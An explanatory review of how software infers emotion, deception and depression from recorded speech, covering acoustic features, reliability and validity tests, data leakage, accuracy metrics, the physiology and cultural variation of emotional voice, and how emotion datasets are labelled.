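# Scientific validity of AI inferences about emotion, deception and mental illness from the voice

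## Inferring mental states from a voice: the steps and the tests of validity

Voice-based inference of mental states is the use of software to estimate from recorded speech what a person feels, whether they are lying, or whether they have a psychiatric disorder. Most of this software relies at least partly on paralinguistic features, which describe how someone speaks (pitch, loudness, rate, pauses, voice quality) rather than the words they say. Each question has its own line of work. Speech emotion recognition assigns an emotion label or rating to a recording. Voice stress analysis uses devices and programs whose makers claim they can detect stress or lying. Medical researchers look for vocal biomarkers, which are voice measurements that might serve as signs of a disorder such as depression.

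Psychologists and psychiatrists studied the acoustics of emotion well before engineers tried to automate the judgement. Schuller's *Speech Emotion Recognition* dates the first patent to the late 1970s and what was arguably the first research paper on automatic recognition to 1996. The "Handy Truster", a commercial gadget sold with the claim that it could sense stress and deception, appeared around the turn of the millennium. A video game that promised to catch lies through a microphone followed about ten years later, to poor reviews. According to *Speech Emotion Recognition in Mental Health*, by Jordan, Terrisse and colleagues, researchers had plenty of methods by the late 2000s but could not compare their results, and they began to hold competitions with shared data and rules. In 2012 speech-recognition researchers began to use convolutional neural networks, which learn to pick out patterns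 in a picture of a sound's frequencies over time, and emotion researchers quickly adopted them.

Such systems have found a market in call centres. In the NYU Steinhardt interview *Alexa, Am I Happy?*, Edward Kang, a media scholar at New York University, describes call-centre software that rates whether operators sound pleasant enough, with bonuses for those who do. Developers have also proposed voice analysis for predicting loan defaults, choosing job candidates, screening for mental illness and matching people on dating apps, though Kang knew of no wide use in those areas at the time of the interview.

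### From a recording to a decision

The inference starts with a recording of the voice, which is converted into a numerical description. A model trained on labelled examples turns that description into a score, and someone uses the score to make a decision about the speaker.

Software cuts a recording into windows of 10 to 30 milliseconds, typically starting a new one every 10 milliseconds (O'Shaughnessy, 2025, *Review of Automatic Estimation of Emotions in Speech*). The voice barely changes within so short a window, which makes measurement possible. Prosody, the pattern of pitch, loudness and timing across an utterance, unfolds over hundreds of milliseconds, so the software must then summarise many windows, usually with averages and measures of spread.

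The measurements taken in each window can come from a list that experts drew up by hand. The best-known list is the extended Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set, or eGeMAPS. Eyben, Scherer and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *The Geneva Minimalistic Acoustic Parameter Set (GeMAPS)* because laboratories were computing the same features in different ways and could not compare findings. It reduces a recording to 88 numbers, and *Unsupervised Approaches for Global Prosodic Embedding Extraction* (2026) still describes it as a widely used baseline. The table explains six of its measurements in plain words. The explanations of higher values come from *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026), a study of pain in speech, except the one for pauses, which follows from the definition.

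| Feature | What the software computes | What a higher value means |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | How fast the vocal folds vibrate (the fundamental frequency), in semitones above 27.5 hertz | Higher voice |
| Loudness | An estimate of how intense the sound seems to a listener | Louder voice |
| Jitter | Differences in length between one vibration cycle and the next | Rougher voice |
| Shimmer | Differences in peak amplitude between one cycle and the next | Rougher voice |
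| Speaking rate | Peaks of loudness per second, roughly one per syllable | Faster speech |
| Pauses | Average length of the stretches without vocal-fold vibration | Longer gaps between voiced sounds |

The semitone scale matches human hearing, in which each doubling of frequency sounds like an equal step in pitch. A voice at 110 hertz is 24 semitones above the reference point, and a voice at 220 hertz is 36 semitones above it.

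The measures of rate and pausing are cruder than their names suggest. Eyben and colleagues set no minimum length for an unvoiced stretch, so the "s" in "sad" counts towards the average along with real silences. *Speech Features as Predictors of Momentary Depression Severity*, a pilot study of patients with depressive disorder, took pauses from eGeMAPS but calculated speech rate by counting words in a hand-corrected transcript. Two studies can therefore both report a link between depression and "speech rate" when they measured different things.

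The alternative is a speech embedding, a long list of numbers that a large neural network uses to represent a recording. Engineers first train the network on thousands of hours of unlabelled speech, for example by hiding stretches of sound that it must reconstruct. *Investigating the Impact of Word Informativeness on Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) fed each speech segment to such a network, wav2vec 2.0, and took the output of its last layer, which is one list of numbers per slice of sound. It then averaged the lists over the segment and added their standard deviations. An embedding can hold far more detail than 88 features, but no single entry has a name like "jitter", and the same numbers can also encode the words and the speaker's identity.

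Whichever description the developers choose, they then need labelled examples, and the source of the labels depends on the target. For emotion, the labels usually come from listeners. Schuller puts the norm at five or more raters per recording, whose votes or average ratings determine the label, because people disagree about what they hear (and scholars disagree about what an emotion is). Some systems predict categories such as anger or sadness. Others predict positions on scales of arousal (the intensity of the emotion), valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) and sometimes dominance (the degree of control). For deception, the accuracy of a label depends on how well the researcher knows whether the speaker was lying. For depression, the label may come from a clinician or a questionnaire.

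Success at inferring one mental state from the voice is weak evidence of success at inferring another. O'Shaughnessy leaves deception out of his review of emotion recognition, reasoning that liars tend to hide emotion in their speech. In mental health, Jordan and colleagues distinguish programs that first identify emotions and then relate them to a diagnosis from programs that infer the diagnosis directly from acoustic features. They found 14 studies that met their criteria, eight on depression, three on suicide risk and three on psychotic disorders, but the methods varied too much for them to assess the technology directly.

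The trained model turns a new recording into a score, often a number between 0 and 1. The score has no effect until someone sets a threshold and attaches a consequence to it, such as a bonus in a call centre or a referral to a clinic.

### Tone and words

Many systems explicitly analyse the speaker's words. A speech recogniser transcribes the recording, a program looks for emotionally charged words, and the system combines the result with the acoustic features. Words can also influence a system without this explicit analysis, through the embedding. Triantafyllopoulos, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Speech Emotion Recognition Transformers for Linguistic Knowledge*, tested for this with a network that they had trained further on podcast recordings to predict arousal, valence and dominance. They transcribed the test recordings automatically and had a speech synthesiser read the transcripts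 in a neutral voice, so that any remaining emotion was in the text.

The researchers scored agreement with human raters on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Agreement on arousal (intensity) fell from .745 on the original recordings to .041 on the synthetic ones, while agreement on valence (pleasantness) fell only from .634 to .386. The network had therefore been judging intensity almost wholly from the sound, and pleasantness to a considerable extent from the words. The words may matter even more than .386 suggests, since the automatic transcripts had an error rate of about 35%. When the researchers froze the network's original layers and trained only a final output step, valence agreement on synthetic speech dropped to .015, so the reliance on words arose during the emotion training.

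In the same experiments, the network gave isolated negative words such as "dreadful" an average valence of .412 and positive ones .588, though the synthetic voice was not meant to express emotion. A company that builds on embeddings and advertises an analysis of tone alone would need to run a test of this kind to know whether its claim is true. Dependence on words also ties a system to a language, whereas acoustic cues, according to O'Shaughnessy, carry over between languages more readily.

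### Reliability and validity

Psychologists developed the standard checks on a measurement in the 1950s, for questionnaires and aptitude tests. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements, or different judges, give the same result. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) placed reliability and validity on a continuum, where reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by very similar methods and validity is agreement between attempts by very different methods. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied these ideas to computer systems and singled out test–retest reliability, which means that measuring something again later should give the same answer if the thing itself has not changed.

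Some voice features are not stable from one recording to the next. In *Digital remote assessment of speech acoustics in cognitively unimpaired adults*, the researchers recorded people repeatedly and computed an intraclass correlation, which comes close to 1 when differences between people stay stable across sessions. The values ranged from −0.06 to 0.97, depending on the feature, the speaking task and the number of recordings averaged. Pitch was the only feature that reached 0.75, their threshold for good reliability, from a single recording. Jitter reached it only when two or three recordings were averaged. Pause duration in two of the speaking tasks stayed below 0.5 even after averaging two. A program that judges someone by the pauses in one phone call therefore relies on a measurement that could easily differ the next day. This test is harder to interpret for emotion, because a mood can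 change between recordings and a different value may then be correct.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the thing it is named after and not something else. The measure should agree with other established measures of the same thing (convergent validity), and it should not track things it was never meant to measure (discriminant validity). Campbell and Fiske's classic example of failure is a test of "social intelligence" from the 1930s. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at only .23 to .31, but with tests of general mental alertness in the same format at .31 to .48. There was little reason to think the test measured anything separate from mental alertness.

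A depression detector can have the same problem. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, gives the example of a diagnostic tool that actually identifies people with anxiety or chronic pain, conditions that often accompany depression but may need different treatment. Its measured accuracy for depression could still be high. Coston proposes comparing the program's predictions with both the intended outcome and the outcome it should not be predicting, after adjusting for how common each is. If the errors are statistically smaller for the intended outcome, that is evidence of discriminant validity. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

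Researchers can also check validity against an outside criterion. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) describe the usual procedure, in which the investigator gives the test, obtains an independent measure of the outcome on the same people and computes the correlation. The hard part is making sure the measure is independent. Machine-learning researchers normally hold back some labelled recordings and check whether the model reproduces their labels, which Jacobs and Wallach explicitly distinguish from checking against an outside criterion. If a program trained on questionnaire scores reproduces the scores for new recordings, this shows that it can imitate the questionnaire. It does not show whether the program can identify people whom a clinician would diagnose after an interview.

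Even a test on held-back recordings overstates accuracy if the same voices appear in training. Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, tested a network on 714 segments of clinical interviews with 38 people. When the training data included other segments from those 38 people, the network correctly classified 97.65% of the test segments as coming from a depressed or a non-depressed speaker. When they trained it on the same amount of speech from other people only, accuracy was 58.74%. This is data leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the training set. A speaker-independent test avoids this problem by using people whose voices were not in the training data. Schuller, Steidl and Batliner (2009), in *The INTERSPEECH 2009 Emotion Challenge*, built one by training on children from one school and testing on children from another, when most studies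 in the field still let speakers overlap or could not rule it out.

### Accuracy and its alternatives

Accuracy, the share of all cases that a program classifies correctly, is the most quoted figure and the easiest to misread. Take 1,000 people, 100 of them depressed, and a program that flags nobody. It is right about the 900 who are not depressed, so it is 90% accurate. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, is 0%, and its specificity, the share of non-cases that it clears, is 100%. Unweighted average recall takes the share of each class that the program identifies correctly and averages over the classes, so that common ones do not dominate. Here that is the average of 0% and 100%, or 50%, which is what tossing a coin would achieve. Youden's J, which dates from 1950, has the formula

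J = sensitivity + specificity − 1,

as Weisstein, in *Youden's J Statistic*, sets it out. A perfect test has a J of 1. For the program that flags nobody, J is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0.

A better program might flag 70 of the 100 depressed people and wrongly flag 180 of the other 900. Its accuracy would be only 79%, lower than the useless program's, but its unweighted average recall would be 75% and its J would be 0.5. (With two classes, J is always twice the unweighted average recall, minus one.) The same problem arose with real data in the 2009 challenge. Always guessing the more common of the two classes, "not negative", would have given 70.1% accuracy, whereas one of the organisers' baseline systems had an accuracy of 65.5% and an unweighted average recall of 67.7%. The organisers therefore ranked entries by unweighted average recall.

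All these figures depend on the threshold. Lowering it catches more true cases but also wrongly flags more healthy people. Researchers often choose the threshold at which J is highest, but if they find it using the test recordings, they leak information from the test and will report a result that is too good. Even when sensitivity and specificity are measured correctly, the share of flagged people who are depressed also depends on how common depression is among the people tested.

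## How feelings change the voice, and what else changes it

A program can estimate a feeling from a voice only if the feeling changes the sound, and only if that change differs from those caused by a bad phone line, a sore throat or politeness. There is good evidence that emotions, at least strong ones, change the voice. Most of the difficulty lies in telling those changes apart from changes with other causes.

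### From arousal to sound

Speech begins when air from the lungs passes between the vocal folds, two bands of tissue in the larynx (voice box), and makes them vibrate. The speed of the vibration sets the pitch. The throat, tongue and lips then shape the resulting sound into vowels and consonants. Emotional arousal affects all of these stages.

Anger, fear and joy all activate the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action. O'Shaughnessy's list of possible effects includes a faster heartbeat, higher blood pressure, altered breathing, a dry mouth, trembling muscles and more air pressure below the vocal folds. The extra pressure makes the voice louder. Tighter muscles in the larynx make the folds vibrate faster, which raises the pitch. The airflow also starts and stops more abruptly, which adds energy at high frequencies and makes the voice sound sharper. According to *Communication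 of Emotions in Vocal Expression and Music Performance* (Juslin and Laukka, 2003), a tense throat also narrows and the vocal tract shortens, which raises its lowest resonance. Speech usually speeds up as well. Sadness tends to have the opposite effects, making speech slower and lower, with less high-frequency energy. Slowed speech is also one of the signs researchers look for in depression.

In 1986, the psychologist Klaus Scherer used this physiology to make detailed predictions about how emotions change the voice. Juslin and Laukka reviewed 104 studies of vocal expression and checked his predictions for four emotions on eight voice features. Of the 32 predictions, 27 had the right direction. However, 90 of the 104 studies used actors' portrayals, so some of the agreement may simply mean that actors know what an agitated person sounds like.

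### Push and pull

Scherer distinguishes two kinds of influence on an emotional voice. Push effects come from the body, where tense muscles and quick breathing alter the voice whether or not the speaker wants them to. Pull effects come from social norms and the speaker's goals, which shift the voice towards what the situation calls for. If a shop assistant greets a customer brightly just after getting bad news, the bright tone is mostly a pull effect. Juslin and Laukka expect most emotional speech to combine the two.

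Pull, the shaping of the voice to suit social expectations, is possible because humans have unusual control over the larynx. Juslin and Laukka describe three levels of control. A shriek of pain needs no learning, and the brain stem seems to be enough to produce it. Rhesus monkeys have some control over whether to call, since they can learn to call more often in return for food. Among primates, only humans have a direct nerve connection from the motor cortex to the cells that drive the larynx, which lets them shape the exact sound, as in singing or imitating someone.

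Speakers can deliberately change the same features that arousal changes, by talking more quietly, more slowly or at a lower pitch. Jitter, the small irregularity between cycles of vocal fold vibration, may be harder to control. Juslin and Laukka suggest that this is one reason studies of actors gave inconsistent results for jitter. Jitter is also hard to measure reliably, so it may not be useful even if speakers can't easily fake it.

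People can therefore sound calm or angry without being so. The bonuses for a pleasant tone give the call-centre operators in the previous section a reason to manage their voices, and liars have a reason to manage theirs because they want to be believed. Scherer (2003), in *Vocal communication of emotion*, suggests that every expression made in front of other people is partly a portrayal.

### Direction of the changes, and their unknown size

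Juslin and Laukka listed which studies had found each feature to be high, medium or low for each emotion. The table counts those findings. Each cell gives the number of findings in the most common direction, out of all the findings for that feature. A few studies count twice because they appear under two directions. In some cases this is probably because the researchers had recorded two varieties of an emotion, such as crying despair and quiet sorrow.

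| Emotion | Pitch | Loudness | Speech rate | High-frequency energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 33 of 43 high | 30 of 32 high | 28 of 35 fast | 22 of 22 high |
| Happiness | 34 of 38 high | 20 of 26 high | 22 of 33 fast | 13 of 17 high |
| Fear | 28 of 39 high | 11 of 22 high | 24 of 29 fast | 8 of 16 high |
| Sadness | 40 of 45 low | 29 of 32 low | 30 of 36 slow | 19 of 19 low |

The split results for fear may reflect intensity: mild fear is often quiet, and panic is loud.

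The table doesn't show how large the changes are because Juslin and Laukka could not calculate this. Very few studies reported enough data, and the studies measured change from different starting points. Some compared angry speech with neutral speech, and others compared it with the average of all the emotions they had recorded. That average depends on which emotions were included, so joy may seem high-pitched in a study that also includes boredom and sadness, and less so in one that includes panic. A count of this kind also gives a study of a single speaker as much weight as a study of 100. It is good evidence that angry speech is usually louder, but it doesn't show how much louder.

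Larrouy-Maestri, Poeppel and Pell (2024), in *The Sound of Emotional Prosody*, reviewed research published since 1996 and found no consensus on how specific emotions sound. They note that people often sound lower when sad than when happy, but that it is unknown how much lower a voice has to be before it sounds sad. They also describe an analysis of more than 3,000 minutes of recordings from around the world, in which the relationship between acoustic features and emotions varied from one collection to the next. In their view, the idea that every emotion has its own acoustic signature is illusory.

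Some of the disagreement comes from the labels. Scherer points out that "anger" covers both explosive rage and a cold, controlled anger, which sound different, and that researchers generally do not specify which one they recorded. "Positive emotion" is also a broad label. Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues cite work in which pitch was higher for joy and amusement but lower for lust and admiration. Many researchers also play their recordings to a few judges and discard those whose emotion the judges fail to recognise. The remaining clips are more alike than the original set, and probably more stereotyped, so the link between sound and emotion looks more consistent than it is.

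### Arousal and pleasantness

Anger and happiness look much the same in the table. Both usually raise the voice's pitch, loudness, speed and high-frequency energy. A program that used only these features could separate either emotion from sadness fairly easily, but would have trouble telling anger from happiness.

Scherer's explanation is that pitch, loudness and rate mostly follow arousal, while the pleasantness of an emotion may have more effect on voice quality and articulation, which few of the early studies measured. This is physically plausible, because smiling tends to raise the resonances of the vocal tract and frowning tends to lower them. Pitch, loudness and timing also seem to be more regular in happy and tender speech than in angry, frightened or sad speech, though Juslin and Laukka based this on only a handful of studies and regarded it as a hypothesis.

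Actors, at least, can convey more than arousal with their voices, although some researchers have argued that the voice conveys nothing else. In 1996, Scherer and his colleague Banse tested listeners with 224 clips in which actors portrayed 14 emotions. The listeners chose the right emotion 48% of the time, when guessing would have given about 7%. If the voice conveyed only arousal, they should often have mistaken hot anger for elation, but they consistently confused hot anger only with cold anger and contempt, which are also unpleasant. In the summary by Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues, hot anger was high and bright with limited movement in pitch, and elation was high with somewhat more movement.

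Even so, listeners find joy relatively hard to hear. In studies from 11 Western countries compiled by Scherer, listeners identified anger with an average accuracy of 77%, sadness 71%, fear 61% and joy 57%. In images of faces, joy is the easiest emotion to recognize, at 95%. Similarly, the neural network from the previous section judged the intensity of podcast speech almost wholly from the sound but relied heavily on the words to judge pleasantness. O'Shaughnessy also regards tone as the better guide to arousal and suggests that words may be the better guide to pleasantness.

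### Acted and spontaneous speech

Most of this evidence comes from actors, so it may not apply to people who are not performing. Earlier comparisons of acted and spontaneous clips had mixed results, some from small samples. In one, 78% of participants could tell the two apart better than chance, while participants in others could not.

Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger (2017), in *The Mirror to Our Soul?*, assembled a much larger set of 1,877 single-sentence clips from 23 collections in five languages. They classified each clip as posed or spontaneous from the original researchers' descriptions. Listeners rated the spontaneous clips as more genuinely emotional, even when the researchers controlled for the emotion's intensity. There were only a few acoustic differences between the two types. Spontaneous expressions of high intensity conveyed specific emotions about as well as acted ones had in earlier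 research, and the emotions became more distinct as intensity increased.

This result helps voice analysis only if people often speak with high emotional intensity, and they rarely seem to. The researchers knew that intense spontaneous clips were scarce, so they collected more spontaneous than posed clips to improve their chances of finding enough. Recordings of natural speech often come from settings such as group discussions, where people restrain themselves. Customer-service calls are probably similar, so the software mostly has to classify mild expressions, which are the hardest to tell apart. Juslin and colleagues also note that the same emotion at two intensities can differ more acoustically than two different emotions at the same intensity.

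Very intense expressions are not easy to interpret either. *The paradoxical role of emotional intensity in the perception of vocal affect* describes three experiments in which 90 participants judged non-speech sounds ranging from mild to extreme. Participants could tell how intense and how aroused the sounds were, and they classified moderate and strong emotions clearly. But the type of emotion and its pleasantness were most ambiguous at peak intensity.

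The same thing happens with sounds from real events. In *Loud and unclear*, Atias, Todorov and colleagues (2019) studied the cries of people in extreme situations, including lottery winners. Listeners could not tell extremely pleasant situations from extremely unpleasant ones. The more money the winners had won, the more negative their reactions sounded. Context could also change how listeners interpreted a cry.

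These findings are compatible with those of Juslin and colleagues, who left out screams, crying and laughter. A spoken sentence is unlikely to be as intense as a scream, so their "high" intensity may well match the moderate and strong range where listeners in the other experiments did best. An alarm that responds to screams might therefore detect that something extreme was happening but be unable to tell a celebration from an assault.

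### Listeners from other cultures

People can recognise emotions in the voices of speakers from other cultures, but they do better with speakers from their own. To compare experiments that offered listeners different numbers of options, Juslin and Laukka converted each accuracy score to a scale on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, as if the listener had always chosen between two options. The average was 0.90 when speakers and listeners shared a culture and 0.84 when they did not. In a test with five options, these averages correspond to roughly 69% and 57% correct, which is a wider gap.

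The cross-cultural disadvantage depended on the emotion. Accuracy was 0.93 within a culture and 0.91 across cultures for anger, and almost the same for sadness, but for happiness it fell from 0.87 to 0.74. The cross-cultural averages come from only five to seven studies per emotion, so the exact figures are uncertain. The pattern also appears in Scherer's compilation, where listeners in the one non-Western country with data identified joy only 28% of the time.

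Scherer also reports his own large experiment, in which listeners in nine countries in Europe, Asia and North America judged emotions in clips of German actors speaking no real words. Average accuracy was 66%. The mistakes were very similar in all the countries, which he took as evidence that people everywhere share some rules for interpreting voices. But accuracy fell as the listeners' language became less similar to German, so listeners also seem to depend on learned patterns. Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues cite many later studies in which listeners did better with speakers from their own culture. They conclude that culture shapes both how people express emotion and how they hear it. A program trained on recordings and ratings from one country may therefore work less well in another.

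Listeners can agree with one another and still be wrong. In the 1970s Scherer recorded German and American men in simulated jury discussions, and he had ratings of their personalities from the men themselves and from people who knew them. Listeners tended to judge men with warm, resonant, low-pitched voices as emotionally stable. There was no relationship between how high a man's voice was and how stable he was. (The listeners were more successful with extroversion, which did have audible signs.)

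### Other causes of the same changes

Even when a feeling changes the voice, a recording may not capture the change. Scherer notes that distance and noise can distort vocal cues before they reach a listener, and the same is true of a microphone. In the open air, sound level drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a phone that slips from 5 to 20 centimetres from the mouth records the same voice 12 decibels quieter. Many devices adjust the recording level automatically to compensate, which also hides real changes in loudness.

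Telephone lines cut off speech above about 3,200 hertz, according to O'Shaughnessy. One common measure of voice quality compares the strongest energy below 2,000 hertz with the strongest energy between 2,000 and 5,000 hertz, and a phone call loses more than half of that upper band. High-frequency energy was the most consistent sign of anger in the table above, so an angry voice may seem milder over the phone. Digital compression and background noise can also distort fine measurements such as jitter and shimmer, and noise can fill pauses so that software misses them.

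The speaker's physical state also affects the voice. A cold can swell the vocal folds, making them vibrate more slowly and less evenly, so the voice sounds lower and rougher. Tired people often speak more slowly and in a flatter tone, much as sad people do. Pitch is usually lower just after waking than later in the day. Being recorded can also be stressful, and Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues point out that stress affects the voice. This is one argument for recording actors, who are used to microphones. Job candidates in recorded interviews may lack that experience, and nervousness can change how they sound.

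Lasting differences between people can be larger than the effects of a mood. Men's voices typically have a pitch of around 120 hertz and women's around 210 hertz, a gap of almost ten semitones. Pitch also changes with age, and older people tend to speak more slowly. Languages differ in their typical rate and use of pitch, and tone languages such as Mandarin use pitch to distinguish words. Even within a language, two people in the same mood will produce different acoustic measurements if they say different things, because the measurements depend on the length of an utterance and the sounds in it. Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues observe that researchers rarely balance their material for this.

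Developers can remove some of this variation by comparing each recording with the same speaker's usual voice. This requires earlier recordings of that person, ideally made with a similar microphone and in a neutral mood, and a company analysing a first-time caller has none. The method also removes anything already present in the earlier recordings. If someone was depressed when they were recorded, for example, their slow speech is counted as normal for them.

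### Unreliable measurements and weaker correlations

The differences between speakers also affect how one should read the reliability figures in the previous section, where pitch did best. In its simplest form, the intraclass correlation behind those figures is

variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance within a person).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the average pitch of people in a mixed group of men and women has a standard deviation of 5 semitones, and that each person's pitch varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1.5. The intraclass correlation, a measure of reliability, is 25 ÷ (25 + 2.25), or 0.92. In a group of women only, the standard deviation between people might be 2.5 semitones, and the same daily variation then gives 6.25 ÷ (6.25 + 2.25), or 0.74. The measurements are equally precise in both groups, but the correlation is higher in the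 mixed group because the people in it differ more. A feature with a high intraclass correlation is good for telling people apart, whereas a program for detecting moods needs to pick up changes within one person.

Low reliability weakens any relationship that researchers hope to find. Charles Spearman, a psychologist, worked out the size of the effect in 1904:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second measure).

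The formula follows from the assumption that each measurement is a true value plus random error. Reliability is then the share of the measurement's variance that comes from the true values. Random errors in the two measures are unrelated, so they increase the spread of each measure but leave the covariance (how far the two vary together) unchanged. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so random error shrinks it toward zero.

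If a voice feature has a reliability of 0.6, a mood questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, and the true correlation between the feature and the mood is 0.5, the observed correlation will be 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.32. The feature would account for 25% of the variation in mood with perfect measurement, but it accounts for only about 10% of the variation in questionnaire scores. Even a perfect true correlation would produce an observed correlation of only about 0.65.

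Averaging several recordings helps a little. Under the same assumptions, the average of two recordings has a reliability of 0.75 instead of 0.6, which raises the observed correlation from 0.32 to 0.36. This works only if the mood stays the same between recordings; otherwise, averaging blurs what the researchers want to measure. Some features, such as some of the pause durations in the previous section, remain unreliable even after averaging.

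Researchers sometimes use the formula in reverse, dividing the observed correlation by the square root to estimate the true one. This is reasonable for studying whether mood and voice are related at all, but anyone using the feature to assess a person has only the unreliable measurement and should go by the smaller, observed correlation. The formula also fails when the errors in the two measures are related. If a bad night's sleep makes someone speak slowly and answer the questionnaire more gloomily, speech rate and questionnaire scores will correlate more strongly than the formula predicts, and part of the apparent link between voice and mood will be due to lack of sleep.

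## What counts as the true emotion in the training data

The mood questionnaires in the previous section contain errors, but speakers answer them about their own feelings. Developers of speech emotion recognition rarely ask speakers how they feel. They train their models on recordings that other people have labelled. Even a model that matches those labels perfectly has only learned to predict what listeners would say about a voice, and it may still be wrong about how the speaker feels.

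### Expressed, perceived and felt emotion

Labels come from three sources. Researchers can ask an actor to perform an emotion and use the instruction as the label, which records expressed emotion. They can play the recording to listeners and use their answers, which record perceived emotion. Or they can ask the speaker, whose report is the closest available evidence of felt emotion. If an actor tries to sound frightened, sounds sad to most listeners and actually feels bored, the correct label is "fear" for expressed emotion, "sadness" for perceived emotion and "boredom" for felt emotion.

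Few collections of recordings include speakers' reports of their own emotions. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, knew of only two sets of audio recordings whose speakers had rated themselves on numerical scales. They compared those ratings with listeners' ratings, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In MuSE, a set of monologues, speakers rated themselves immediately after talking, and their agreement with listeners was 0.30 for valence (pleasantness) and −0.04 for arousal (intensity). In IEMOCAP, a set of acted conversations, speakers rated themselves after watching the recordings, and agreement was 0.78 for valence and 0.56 for arousal. Watching themselves put the IEMOCAP speakers partly in a listener's position, which probably explains some of the difference.

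Speakers don't always report a single emotion. In *Semantic Differentiation in Speech Emotion Recognition*, a 2025 study, participants watched film scenes, each chosen to evoke a particular emotion. They reported the intended emotion 97% of the time, but they also reported other emotions 89% of the time. In more than a fifth of cases, one of the other emotions was the strongest.

### From five votes to one label

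For natural speech, researchers mostly rely on listeners to label the emotion. *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) describes MSP-Podcast, the best-known collection, which took ten years to build. The collection has 267,905 short clips from podcasts, 409 hours in total. At least five people labelled each clip by choosing anger, sadness, happiness, surprise, fear, disgust, contempt or neutral, or by typing in another emotion.

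Researchers usually need one label per clip, so they count the votes. Under the majority rule, an emotion needs more than half the votes. Under the plurality rule, which Busso and colleagues use, it only needs more votes than any other emotion. The table applies both rules to three examples from Chou's *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025).

| Five votes | Majority rule | Plurality rule |
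|---|---|---|
| Neutral, neutral, neutral, angry, sad | Neutral | Neutral |
| Neutral, neutral, happy, angry, sad | No label | Neutral |
| Neutral, neutral, angry, angry, sad | No label | No label |

In the second example, three of the five listeners heard some emotion, yet the clip enters the dataset as neutral speech.

The result also depends on who is on the panel. Suppose that 60% of all listeners would hear joy in a clip and 40% would hear surprise. A random panel of five would have a majority for joy 68% of the time, and the other 32% of the time the "true" emotion would be surprise. Individual raters can differ greatly. Two of the IEMOCAP raters in Chou's analysis each labelled about 6,000 clips, choosing one of four emotions for each clip. One chose neutral 8% of the time and the other 53%, although they did not label exactly the same clips.

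Researchers often leave clips without a winning emotion out of their tests. In an earlier release of MSP-Podcast, Chou found that the majority rule would remove 47% of the test clips and the plurality rule 17%. In the final release, 48,180 clips (18%) have no agreed label. Busso and colleagues built one test set with 400 clips for each of the eight emotions, leaving out clips without an agreed label and clips that raters labelled "other". Organisers of research competitions have used early versions of this set. Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) report in *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* that about 19% of the training clips in the 2025 competition lacked consensus, but none of the test clips did.

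Competitors have handled the ambiguous training clips differently. Jon, Jin and colleagues (2025) left them out in *MATER*. A team in the 2024 competition (*MSP-Podcast SER Challenge 2024*, 2024) discarded the votes of raters who often disagreed with the consensus, then recounted. This produces more labels but excludes the raters most likely to hear something different.

The filtering is done because a single answer can't be marked right or wrong if the listeners did not agree on one. But a call centre cannot drop its ambiguous calls in advance. Busso and colleagues also made a test set without first searching for emotional clips, which should be closer to everyday speech. In that set, 19% of clips had no agreed label. Agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.29, compared with 0.51 in the balanced set. Part of the gap arises because nearly half of the everyday clips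 were neutral, and kappa gives less credit for agreement when raters are likely to agree by chance.

Agreement across the whole collection is now 0.41, while *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) reported 0.23 for an earlier release. The improvement followed a change of raters. In 2021 Busso and colleagues noticed that some of their online workers seemed to be bots, including some that labelled every clip in a batch "happy". They removed 430 workers and hired students, who received weekly reports on how well they agreed with the other raters. Students who fell below a minimum had to relabel clips on which they had differed from the others, and then saw the others' answers. These changes surely removed a lot of careless labelling. They may also have taught the students to give the answers they expected from the others, which raises agreement whether or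 not it brings the labels closer to the speaker's emotion.

### The same recordings with different labels

Performed and perceived emotion can be compared directly in Emozionalmente, an Italian collection that labels every clip with both the emotion the speaker simulated and the emotion perceived by five listeners. It contains 6,902 recordings of 431 people, with 986 clips each for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and a neutral tone. In October 2026, Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues used the collection in *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* to test how much the choice of label changes the results.

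Individual judgements matched the performed emotion 66% of the time. The most common answer among the five listeners matched it 79% of the time, but this overstates a single listener's accuracy because the group often outvotes one person's mistake. Listeners recognised neutral speech most often and tended to confuse fear with sadness, joy with surprise and disgust with sadness.

The researchers measured agreement among listeners with Krippendorff's alpha:

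alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

Alpha was 0.476, so listeners disagreed about half as often as they would have by guessing. Two people who heard the same clip chose different emotions roughly 45% of the time. Excluding judgements that listeners had flagged for poor sound quality raised alpha only to 0.501, so bad recordings were not the main cause of the disagreement. How well the listeners' choices matched the performed emotion depended heavily on how much the listeners agreed with each other.

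| Votes for the most common answer | Clips | Share of clips | Matches the performed emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1,792 | 26% | 100% |
| 4 of 5 | 1,909 | 28% | 87% |
| 3 of 5 | 2,070 | 30% | 66% |
| 2 of 5, no tie | 416 | 6% | 48% |
| Tie | 715 | 10% | 60% |

Giordano and colleagues then trained small classifiers on the output of three large speech networks and tested them on 1,380 clips from new speakers. The best classifier had an unweighted average recall of 0.825 when it learned the performed emotion and was tested on it. The best one for the listeners' most common answer reached 0.746. Guessing would give 0.143. (The researchers picked the best classifiers by their test results, so both scores are somewhat optimistic.)

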